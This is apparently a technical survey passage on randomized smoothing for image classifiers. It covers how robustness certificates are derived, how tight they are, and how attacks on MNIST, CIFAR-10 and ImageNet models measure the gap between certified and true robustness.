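# Classifier-agnostic and classifier-aware robustness certificates for randomly smoothed models

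## What a smoothed classifier is and what a certificate proves

Randomized smoothing turns a machine-learning classifier into a second classifier with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size can alter its answer. The guarantee is meant to protect against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker designs to make a classifier err. When a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker can usually make it return a different class with a change too slight for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how most defenses that only seemed to work later failed against stronger attacks, and a proof is the obvious way to avoid this.

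The guarantee often understates how robust the classifier is. The standard proof uses only the distribution of the added noise and one measured probability, so it has to hold for the least robust classifier consistent with that probability. The classifier in use is usually more robust, but how much more we can prove depends on what we know about it.

### From base classifier to smoothed classifier

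A smoothed classifier g combines any classifier f, called the base classifier, with random noise ε drawn from a smoothing distribution. It returns the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of the input x. Formally, g(x) is the class c that maximizes Pr[f(x + ε) = c], and this maximum is the top-class probability p. For images, the noise is usually Gaussian, and every color value of every pixel receives its own random number, drawn with standard deviation σ.

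The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If those numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the photograph by about 194 in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The perturbations have a length of around 1, which Cohen and colleagues calculate is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. A perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies in only one direction, and the noise has standard deviation σ along any one direction. If δ is short compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions therefore overlap heavily. A shift of half a σ, for example, leaves about 80 percent of the two distributions in common. This overlap limits how much the frequencies with which f returns each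 class can change.

Noise reduces accuracy, since f must recognize images through it. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of their smoothed classifiers still fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1.

In a small example, an image has three pixels, each black or white, and the base classifier returns "dark" when at least two are black. The noise switches each pixel to the other color independently with probability 0.3. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of noise for discrete data. If the image is all black, all three pixels stay black with probability 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 0.441, so p = 0.784 and the smoothed classifier returns "dark". If an attacker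 changes one pixel to white, the probability of "dark" drops to 0.616, which is still more than half, so the smoothed classifier still returns "dark". If the attacker changes two pixels, the probability drops to 0.384 and the smoothed classifier no longer returns "dark".

### What a certificate asserts

A certificate proves that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant for every perturbation up to a stated size, in practice by bounding a probability. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) defines a certificate as any lower bound on the probability of the winning class under perturbations of the allowed size, and counts it as successful if the bound exceeds one half. A class with more than half the probability beats every rival, so the prediction cannot have changed. With more than two classes, this condition is stricter than necessary,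 because a class can win with 40 percent if the runner-up has 30. Most methods use it anyway, because bounding the probability of every rival class from samples is statistically harder.

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size that a certificate covers at a given input. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 percent on ImageNet at radius 0.5, while the classifier labeled 67 percent of images correctly with no attacker present. The 18-point gap can include both images whose prediction changes under some perturbation shorter than 0.5 and images for which no such perturbation exists but the proof was too weak to establish that.

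An exact certificate would separate the two. Lee and colleagues call a certificate exact only if it is both sufficient and necessary for robustness, so an attack exists wherever it fails to certify robustness. It gives the true worst case for the particular smoothed classifier, and no valid certificate can be larger. Ettedgui and colleagues call this the perfect certificate. The gap is the difference between the exact certificate and the one actually computed, expressed as a probability, a radius or a certified accuracy. In the three-pixel image, the exact certified radius is one altered pixel.

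Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the person certifying estimates it by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a cautious lower bound. This leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. That chance is the failure probability α, which is set in advance. Cohen and colleagues used 0.001.

A certificate guarantees that if the image received lies within the certified radius of some clean original, the smoothed classifier gives both the same label. It does not guarantee that the label is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 on every input, which makes it certified everywhere but useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified for the wrong class. Rotating an image or shifting it sideways can easily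 move it outside any certified radius while leaving its content easy to recognize.

Direct verification works out how far an unsmoothed network's outputs can move, which requires the network's architecture and weights and takes more computation as the network grows. Smoothing requires only the base classifier's answers on noisy inputs. It became the usual choice for large models because in 2019 it was the only certified defense that anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet images. Smoothing is still mostly used for large networks and direct verification for smaller ones, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. But smoothing is no longer the only option for large models. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends a deterministic method to networks with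 billions of parameters, and criticizes smoothing for requiring thousands of network evaluations per image and for the chance of error that α allows.

### A minimum over the classifiers that fit

All certificates for smoothed classifiers rest on one idea. Suppose the person certifying knows a set K of true facts about the base classifier f. Write H(K) for the set of all base classifiers that fit those facts, including classifiers that answer partly at random. For any such classifier h, write q(h) for the lowest probability of the winning class that an attacker can reach, within the allowed perturbation size, when h is the base classifier. The exact value is q(f). But the facts in K do not distinguish f from the other members of H(K), so the best bound that K supports is the minimum of q over the whole set. If K′ contains every fact in K and perhaps some more, then

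min { q(h) : h in H(K) } ≤ min { q(h) : h in H(K′) } ≤ q(f).

Every classifier that fits K′ also fits K, so the second minimum is taken over a subset of the first set and cannot be lower. Both sets contain f because the facts are true of it. Lee and colleagues wrote down the minimum for the case where p is the only fact. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any list of measured properties.

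The certificate is a proof only if the facts are true. If one is false, f may not be in the set, and the minimum may be greater than q(f). The result then looks like a tighter certificate even though it is invalid.

Suppose the certifier is given only p = 0.784 for the three-pixel image. One base classifier with that p returns "dark" whenever the first pixel is black after noise is added, and 28 percent of the time when it is white (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.784). Painting the first pixel of the original image white lowers the probability of "dark" to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.496. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, no classifier with the same p has a lower probability after this change, so this one is called the worst-case classifier. Because 0.496 is just below one half, the certifier cannot certify the prediction against even a one-pixel change. The actual classifier's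 probability after the change is 0.616, which is 0.12 higher, and its true radius is one pixel larger than the certified radius.

An extra fact about the base classifier can raise the minimum only if the current worst-case classifier violates it. For example, the worst-case classifier already labels the clean, all-black image "dark", so knowing that the base classifier does too leaves the minimum at 0.496. Knowing that the base classifier's answer depends only on the number of white pixels does raise the minimum, because it excludes the worst-case classifier, which treats the first pixel differently from the others. The minimum among the remaining classifiers is 0.616, which is the exact value, and the certified radius rises from zero to one.

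### How much the certifier knows

Certificates can be ranked by how much information they use. The lowest-ranked use only p. For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues derived a radius from the class probabilities and proved that it is the largest possible without further information, because for any perturbation longer than this radius, some base classifier has the same probabilities but a smoothed prediction that changes.

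The certifier can learn more about the base classifier by recording more about its answers. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate how steeply the top-class probability changes around the input, while *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the probability of the winning class under a second noise distribution. The three-pixel image is a very favorable case for the second approach. With noise that switches each pixel with probability 0.1, the base classifier returns "dark" with probability 0.972, and only the true base classifier fits both 0.784 and 0.972. Ettedgui and colleagues stress that the additional noise is used only to gather information, so the smoothed classifier that users query and its accuracy stay the same, whereas changing σ alters both.

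A certificate can also use known structure, meaning facts about how the base classifier works inside. Lee and colleagues assume a decision tree that uses each input feature at most once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use the base classifier's Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much its output can change per unit change in input.

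If f is fully known, the set H(K) contains only f, and the minimum is the exact certificate. In principle, measurements could also give the exact certificate. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that under Gaussian noise, the smoothed classifier's derivatives of every order at a single point determine it everywhere. There are infinitely many of these derivatives, and their experiments use only the first-order ones.

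The inequality compares two certificates only when the facts behind one include the facts behind the other. Otherwise, the scale does not determine which certificate is stronger, so a good measurement may give a stronger or weaker certificate than a loose Lipschitz constant. Using both gives a minimum at least as high as using either alone.

A certificate is classifier-agnostic if it depends only on the smoothing distribution and p, and so holds for every base classifier with that p. A certificate that also uses further measurements or known properties of the particular base classifier is classifier-aware. Both terms come from Lee and colleagues, who called for "a classifier-aware guarantee that is tighter than the classifier-agnostic guarantee" after an experiment on smoothed decision trees in which the exact certificate was far above the general one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski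 (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call the general kind "model-agnostic", and Ettedgui and colleagues call the other kind "classifier-specific". This distinction is different from the common one between black-box methods, which only query a model, and white-box methods, which inspect it. For example, Li and colleagues' use of a second noise distribution requires only queries but yields a classifier-aware certificate.

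## Computing the certificate that holds for every classifier

When the top-class probability p is the only known fact about the base classifier, Lee and colleagues find the worst case in two steps. They first fix a perturbation δ and compute

ρ(p) = min { Pr[h(x + δ + ε) = c] : Pr[h(x + ε) = c] = p },

where c is the winning class at the clean input x and h ranges over all classifiers. This minimum is the lowest probability that c can have at the perturbed input x + δ. They then look for the perturbation of size at most r that makes ρ(p) smallest. The certified radius is the largest r at which even that perturbation leaves ρ(p) above one half.

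The certifier cannot try out every possible h, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933, gives the answer directly.

### The worst-case classifier

Noise around x and noise around x + δ can produce the same noisy copy z, but usually with different likelihoods. If h returns c on z, then z adds its likelihood under the clean noise to p, and its likelihood under the perturbed noise to the probability that the attacker wants to lower. The worst-case classifier must therefore return c on copies whose clean likelihoods total p and whose perturbed likelihoods total as little as possible. Copies with the highest ratio of clean to perturbed likelihood add the most to p for a given increase in the perturbed total. According to the lemma, the worst-case classifier returns c wherever this ratio is above some threshold and another class wherever it is below. The threshold is set so that the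 clean total equals p.

Let S be the set of copies whose ratio is at least t, and let p be the probability of S under the clean noise. Among all classifiers that return c with clean probability p, the one that returns c exactly on S gives c the lowest probability at the perturbed input. Any other such classifier must return another class on part of S and return c on some copies outside S that have the same total clean probability, m. The part it drops has a perturbed probability of at most m/t, because the ratio there is at least t. The part it adds has a perturbed probability of more than m/t, because the ratio there is lower. This classifier therefore returns c with a higher probability at the perturbed input.

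Neyman and Pearson developed their lemma to find the best way to decide from one observation which of two distributions produced it. Cohen and colleagues applied it to smoothed models by treating the noise distributions around the clean and perturbed inputs as the two distributions. Certificates that use further measurements rely on a generalized lemma with several constraints.

### Filling regions in order

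When the noise has finitely many outcomes, the certifier can apply the lemma with simple arithmetic. Lee and colleagues group all noisy copies with the same likelihood ratio into one region and sort the regions from the highest ratio to the lowest. The worst-case classifier returns c on whole regions, in that order, until adding the next region would push the total probability of c above p. In that region, it returns c with just enough probability to bring the total to p.

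In the earlier example, the image has three black pixels, the noise switches each pixel with probability 0.3, and the top-class probability is p = 0.784. If the attacker paints the first two pixels white, the third pixel still has the same distribution under noise as in the original image, so the ratio depends only on the first two.

| First two pixels after noise | Probability, clean image | Probability, altered image | Ratio |
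|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0.49 | 0.09 | 5.44 |
| One black, one white | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Both white | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The worst-case classifier returns "dark" on the whole first region, which accounts for 0.49 of the 0.784. The remaining 0.294 is 70 percent of the second region's probability, so the classifier returns "dark" there 70 percent of the time. At the altered image, its probability of "dark" is 0.09 + 0.294 = 0.384.

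The actual base classifier, which returns "dark" when at least two pixels are black, also has a probability of exactly 0.384 at this altered image. It always returns "dark" in the first region, and in the second it returns "dark" when the third pixel is black, which happens 70 percent of the time. It is therefore a worst-case classifier against two altered pixels, where its probability equals the bound, but against one altered pixel its probability exceeded the bound by 0.12.

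To save work, Lee and colleagues find the value of p at which ρ(p) is exactly one half for each radius. Certifying an image then takes a single comparison with that threshold. In the three-pixel example, p must exceed 0.786 to certify one altered pixel and 0.90 to certify two, so the image with p = 0.784 misses the first threshold by less than 0.002. The thresholds depend on the noise, the image size and the radius, and a certifier can reuse them for every model. For ImageNet-sized images, each one took about four days to compute. Lee and colleagues used exact integers throughout because ordinary floating-point arithmetic would have introduced rounding errors of unknown size into the proof. With these thresholds and a standard 50-layer network, they certified 53.8 percent of ImageNet test images against any change to a single color value.

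Continuous noise can also produce just a few regions. Suppose the noise adds to each coordinate a random number drawn uniformly from −γ to γ. Some noisy copies can come only from the clean input (infinite ratio), some from either input (ratio 1), and some only from the perturbed one (ratio 0). The worst-case classifier returns c on the first group, which adds nothing to the perturbed probability of c. Any further clean probability comes from the second group, where each unit adds one unit of perturbed probability. So ρ(p) is p minus the clean probability of the first group, or zero if that is negative. In the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the certified radius is γ(2p − 1). Even at p = 1 the radius is only γ, because shifting one coordinate by γ moves half of the noise to places that the noise around the clean input never reaches, and p doesn't depend on what the classifier returns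 there.

### The Gaussian radius

Gaussian noise reaches everywhere, and its likelihood ratio has a simple form. With ‖δ‖ for the ℓ2 length of the perturbation,

log (clean likelihood / perturbed likelihood) = (‖δ‖² − 2 δ·(z − x)) / (2σ²).

This expression depends on the noisy copy z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio falls as that distance grows. A threshold on the ratio is therefore a threshold on the distance, so the worst-case classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns c in the half-space that contains most of the clean noise and another class in the rest of the space.

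To locate the boundary, write Φ(t) for the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Along any single direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The half-space therefore has clean probability p if its boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The perturbation moves the center of the noise toward the boundary by ‖δ‖, which gives

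ρ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as the center of the noise has not reached the boundary. The certified radius is the distance to the boundary:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

At σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only another 0.38, so large radii require a base classifier that is almost never wrong under noise. The formula for ρ(p) also gives the margin inside the ball. With p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class c with a probability of at least 0.61.

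Under Gaussian noise, perturbations of the same length are equally bad in every direction, so the search over perturbations in the second step only has to check the length. The formula also does not depend on the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues observe that a larger image can tolerate a larger σ before the noise hides its content, so the radii achieved in practice can grow with resolution.

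The derivation assumes the same σ at the clean and the perturbed input. A system that picks σ separately for each image can break this assumption. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, and use a second smoothed model to certify that it is constant.

If the certifier also knows the probability of the runner-up class, a second half-space bounds how far that probability can rise. Write p_A for the top-class probability and p_B for the runner-up's. Under a perturbation of length ‖δ‖, the first falls to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) and the second rises to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds meet at

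R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and this formula reduces to the earlier one. With more classes, the radius can be larger. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05 at σ = 0.5, it is 0.73 instead of 0.64. For p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.3 at the same σ, it is 0.07, while the simpler formula gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless set p_B to 1 − p_A in their experiments, because they had noticed that most of the probability outside the top class usually falls on a single class, so the simplification reduces the radius only slightly.

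### Estimating p from samples

Cohen and colleagues estimate p and compute the radius in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the number k on which the base classifier returns the guessed class.
3. Compute from k, n and the failure probability α a lower bound on p.
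4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the guessed class may have come first in the initial batch partly by luck, and reusing those copies would count that luck as evidence. If the guess is wrong, the procedure nearly always abstains, because a class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most one half, so the bound exceeds one half with a probability of at most α.

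The lower bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which k or more hits in n tries has probability exactly α. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which standard statistics software computes in one line. The bound holds for every n without a large-sample approximation. When n is large, using the bound instead of the true p reduces the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies return the guessed class, the bound at α = 0.001 is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p were known to be 0.9. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.56. A certifier who estimates several quantities has to divide α among their bounds.

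Sampling also limits the radius. If all n copies return the same class, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), which is less than 1. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. A base classifier that returned the same class for every input would also get 1.9, even though its prediction could never change. More samples raise the limit slowly, from 3.2σ for 10,000 copies to about 4.3σ for a million.

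The ceiling is visible in published results. Sun and colleagues tested a standard smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies per image, which puts the ceiling at 1.6. Certified accuracy was 34.8 percent at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. The zero results from the number of samples and σ, and does not show whether an attack of length 2 exists. With σ = 1, the same base classifier had a certified accuracy of 24 percent at radius 2.

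The probability p must also be a share of all noisy copies, including any that the system discards. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting the share of the remaining votes into the formula can certify a ball in which the prediction changes. In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1, and the system keeps only copies below −1 or above 1 and labels them by sign. At the input −0.1, the negative class has 57.6 percent of the kept votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at zero, 0.1 away. Counting every copy, the two classes have probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136, and the runner-up formula gives exactly 0.1. The share of kept votes doesn't work in the formula because the proof compares the probability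 of one fixed set of copies under two noise distributions, while that share is a quotient whose denominator changes as the input moves.

The certificate describes the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can evaluate exactly. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues instead takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who moves an image almost to the edge of the certified ball may bring the probability of c close to one half, making the system abstain most of the time. The guarantee rules out a wrong class, up to the failure probability, but not abstentions.

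### What the generality buys

The derivation does not depend on the internals of the base classifier, so the certifier needs no weights or gradients, and a new architecture needs no new proof. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this extends to models available only through a paid interface, where the certifier can only send noisy inputs and read the answers. The base classifier may also be a chain of several models. Many recent systems first pass the noisy image through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier; the proof applies to the two together as a single base classifier.

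As a result, certified accuracy can improve a great deal while the formula stays the same. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) combines a diffusion model with a classifier trained on the images that the diffusion model denoises worst. The table compares its certified accuracy on ImageNet with Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results, using the best σ for each radius.

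| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of four to five points, but the differences are much larger. They also used a tenth as many noisy copies per image, which lowers certified radii slightly. The improvement therefore comes from base classifiers that recognize noisy images better.

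The formula works with any base classifier, but the resulting radius is not always useful. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls sharply for networks trained only on clean images, because their predictions change under noise and p is low. Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the sampling with a test that needs only one run of the model after the system has chosen its label. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, 56 percent of images passed the test, while the full procedure certified 70 percent. The test also guarantees only that, on average, at most 5 percent of inputs will be wrongly approved, whereas the full procedure gives a guarantee for each input.

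### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues describe their radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), as tight, meaning that no larger radius follows from σ and the class probabilities alone. For any longer perturbation, a half-space classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to it has the same p, but its smoothed prediction changes. For the same reason, the ball cannot be enlarged in just a few directions. Two earlier proofs, one based on differential privacy and the other on information theory, used the same information but gave smaller radii, which a better proof could enlarge.

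The radius is also exact for some base classifiers. Suppose f is a two-class linear classifier that returns the sign of w·x + b. Smoothing doesn't change its predictions, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and most of it leaves x on the same side of the boundary. The distance from x to the boundary is d = |w·x + b|/‖w‖, and p = Φ(d/σ). With this p, the formula gives a certified radius of d for every σ. An attack therefore exists just beyond the certified radius, and the gap is zero.

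Cohen and colleagues also construct a case at the opposite extreme. The input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns class B between −t and t and class A everywhere else. With t = 0.613, noise added to the input 0 lands outside the interval with probability 0.54, so the smoothed classifier returns A there, with a certified radius of 0.1. Moving the input in either direction puts less of the noise inside the interval and raises the probability of A, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite. A slightly wider interval can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero while the true radius stays infinite. The formula must also hold for a classifier that returns A only on one side, which can have the same p of 0.54. A trained network can fall anywhere between the linear classifier and this one, and p alone does not determine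 where.

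## Measuring how much robustness the certificate misses

A certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, the distance to the nearest perturbation that changes the smoothed prediction. The length of any perturbation that changes the prediction is an upper bound, so the certificate misses at most the length of the shortest known attack minus the certified radius. A tighter certificate for the same smoothed classifier raises the lower bound, which shows that the weaker certificate misses at least the difference between the two radii. For a whole test set, the true robust accuracy at a given radius lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

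### Trying every perturbation

When the inputs are discrete and the perturbations are small, the certifier can try every perturbation, and the two limits are equal. Lee and colleagues did this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, after turning every pixel black or white. Their base classifier was a convolutional network, and the noise switched pixels at random, as in the three-pixel example. Each image has 784 pixels, so it has 784 versions with one changed pixel and 306,936 with two. They stopped at two changed pixels; three would have meant 80 million versions of every image.

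The search found that the smoothed classifier stayed correct under every one-pixel change on 95.4 percent of the test images, while the certificate covered 92.1 percent. For two-pixel changes, the figures were 92.6 and 77.4 percent. On a test set of 10,000 images, the certificate therefore missed about 330 robust images at one pixel and about 1,520 at two. Allowing a second pixel lowered the classifier's accuracy in the search by 2.8 points but certified accuracy by 14.7, so most of the drop in certified accuracy came from the proof.

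Lee and colleagues called the certificate reasonably tight at one pixel and too pessimistic at two. They expected this because the proof has to hold for every base classifier. However, the gap does not always grow with the radius. In the three-pixel image, it disappeared at two changed pixels.

The search covers every perturbation, but for a network of this size it still estimates each of the smoothed classifier's predictions from noise samples, so it can misjudge an image on which the vote is close. Smoothed decision trees avoid this problem because their probabilities can be computed exactly. For these trees, Lee and colleagues found that the true worst-case probability exceeded the general bound by an average of 0.358 with one changed feature and 0.402 with two.

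### Two proofs for one model

The same MNIST model also shows how much robustness a certificate can miss by not using one simple fact about the base classifier. Suppose the system adds Gaussian noise to a pixel whose value is 0 or 1, then rounds the result to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. The pixel keeps its value with probability Φ(0.5/σ) and switches otherwise. Pixel-switching noise is therefore equivalent to Gaussian noise followed by a threshold, so a certifier can describe the same smoothed model in two ways. It can treat the noise as pixel switching and the network as the base classifier, or treat the noise as Gaussian and the threshold and network together as the base classifier. Both descriptions give the same votes and therefore the same p.

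The Gaussian description leads to the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Changing r pixels from black to white or back moves the image by √r in the ℓ2 norm, so this radius covers r pixels if it is larger than √r. The proof has to hold for every classifier of Gaussian-noisy images. Write F for the set of all these classifiers and T for those that threshold every pixel before doing anything else. Again, q(h) is the lowest probability that an attacker can reach. T is a subset of F, so

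min { q(h) : h in T, top-class probability p } ≥ min { q(h) : h in F, top-class probability p }.

The left side is the pixel-switching certificate and the right side is the Gaussian one. They usually differ because the Gaussian worst-case classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, and its output depends on the exact gray level of each noisy pixel. A classifier that receives only thresholded pixels can't use those gray levels.

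In the three-pixel example, each pixel keeps its color with probability 0.7, which corresponds to σ = 0.95. After one pixel changes, the Gaussian proof guarantees a probability of only 0.396 for "dark", while the pixel-switching proof guarantees 0.496. The p needed to certify one changed pixel is 0.786 with the pixel-switching proof and 0.853 with the Gaussian proof.

The table gives the results for the MNIST model.

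| Changed pixels | Certified, Gaussian proof | Certified, pixel-switching proof | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 55.7% | 77.4% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 53.9% | – |
| 4 | 11.9% | 52.4% | – |
| 5 | 2.1% | 35.7% | – |
| 6 | 0% | 20.2% | – |
| 7 | 0% | 9.7% | – |

The average certified radius was 1.799 pixels with the Gaussian proof and 3.456 with the pixel-switching proof. Because both proofs are valid, the Gaussian certificate misses at least 1.66 pixels on average, and showing this takes no search or attack. At two changed pixels, where all three figures are available, the Gaussian certificate is 36.9 points below the true value. Using the threshold in the proof recovers 21.7 of those points.

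Lee and colleagues also trained a separate model to suit the Gaussian proof, using Gaussian noise and no threshold. Its average certified radius was 2.378, which is larger than the Gaussian proof gives for the thresholded model but smaller than the pixel-switching proof gives for that model. Since the two models differ, this comparison doesn't measure how much robustness either proof misses.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

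Because trying every perturbation of an image is impossible, an attack searches for one small perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. It usually follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. Here the attack has to target the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the image. That vote has no useful gradient because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every vote unchanged.

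*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces each vote with a score, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The attack draws m noisy copies of the current image, averages their scores, and takes a step that lowers the logarithm of the average. If the step leaves the allowed ball, the attack moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It repeats this, 20 times in the paper's tests, with the same noise throughout to keep the steps consistent.

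Averaging the scores before taking the logarithm makes a large difference. Cohen and colleagues had earlier attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier by maximizing the average loss, which takes the logarithm of each copy's score before averaging. A small change in a copy's score then counts in inverse proportion to that score. It counts 60 times as much on a copy where the correct class scores 0.01 as on one where the correct class scores 0.6, even though the first copy is already misclassified. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker would want a different objective, and Salman and colleagues report that such attacks were ineffective.

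Salman and colleagues tested their attack on Cohen and colleagues' classifiers for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With a single noisy copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. More copies made the attack stronger, bringing the accuracy under attack closer to the certified accuracy, but using more than 128 gave no noticeable improvement. They also tried a method that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. Its estimates are correct on average, but the attack was weak, probably because they vary too much.

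The same attack limits how much a better proof could have raised the certified accuracy of the older classifiers. Salman and colleagues trained new networks on the perturbations that the attack found. The new models' certified accuracy, computed with the old formula, was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under attack. At radius 0.5, the certified accuracy was 58 percent for the new models and 43 percent for the old. The true robust accuracy of the old models therefore lay between 43 and about 58 percent, so even an exact certificate would have added at most about 15 points and couldn't have matched the new models.

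### How close attacks come to the certified radius

Salman and colleagues fixed a radius and asked whether an attack within it succeeds. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, looked for the shortest successful attack on each image and compared its length with the certified radius. Their attack uses the certificates themselves to choose step sizes. The attacker computes the certified radius at the current image and takes a slightly longer step, since a shorter one cannot change the prediction. Once the prediction has changed, the attacker computes the certified radius at the new image, within which the prediction stays wrong, and moves almost that far back toward the original. The attacker repeats this last step to shorten the perturbation.

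They attacked smoothed 18-layer networks on three datasets and counted an attack as successful only if the confidence bounds showed that a different class was winning, so abstentions did not count. For comparison, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-and-project method that Salman and colleagues had adapted. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how far the successful attacks typically exceeded the certified radius.

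| Dataset | σ | Certificate-guided: success | Excess over certified radius | PGD: success | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 90% | 99% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 56% | 92% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 56% | 99% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 127% | 82% | 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 157% | 91% | 188% |

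On CIFAR-10, the true radius of a typical successfully attacked image is at most 1.56 times the certified radius. This leaves room for better certificates, but not for a tenfold improvement. On ImageNet the limit is looser, at about 2.3 to 2.6 times the certified radius. These ratios exclude the images on which the attack failed. Those images may well be the most robust, so a ratio for the whole dataset could be higher.

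Cullen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing defenses. On the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, its successful perturbations exceeded the certified radius by 493 percent. Based on AutoAttack alone, the true radius could be almost six times the certified one, but a better attack on the same model lowers that limit to 1.56 times.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found much larger ratios in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*. They ran three attacks that use only the final label on 200 ImageNet images, against classifiers with σ between 0.05 and 0.25. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries. Successful perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Delattre and colleagues cite this work for a notable gap between certified and empirical robustness.

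Much of the factor of 30 is probably due to weak attacks rather than to the certificate. An attacker who sees only labels has to locate the boundary between two classes by repeated bisection, and near the boundary a vote over few noisy copies changes from one query to the next. Maho and colleagues found that all three attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer copies. Using fewer copies also lowers the certified radius, so it widens the measured gap without changing the true radius of the ideal smoothed classifier. The attackers in Cullen and colleagues' experiments could use gradients, and on ImageNet their perturbations came within about 2.6 times the certified radius. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the networks and noise levels differed.

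### Splitting the gap into parts

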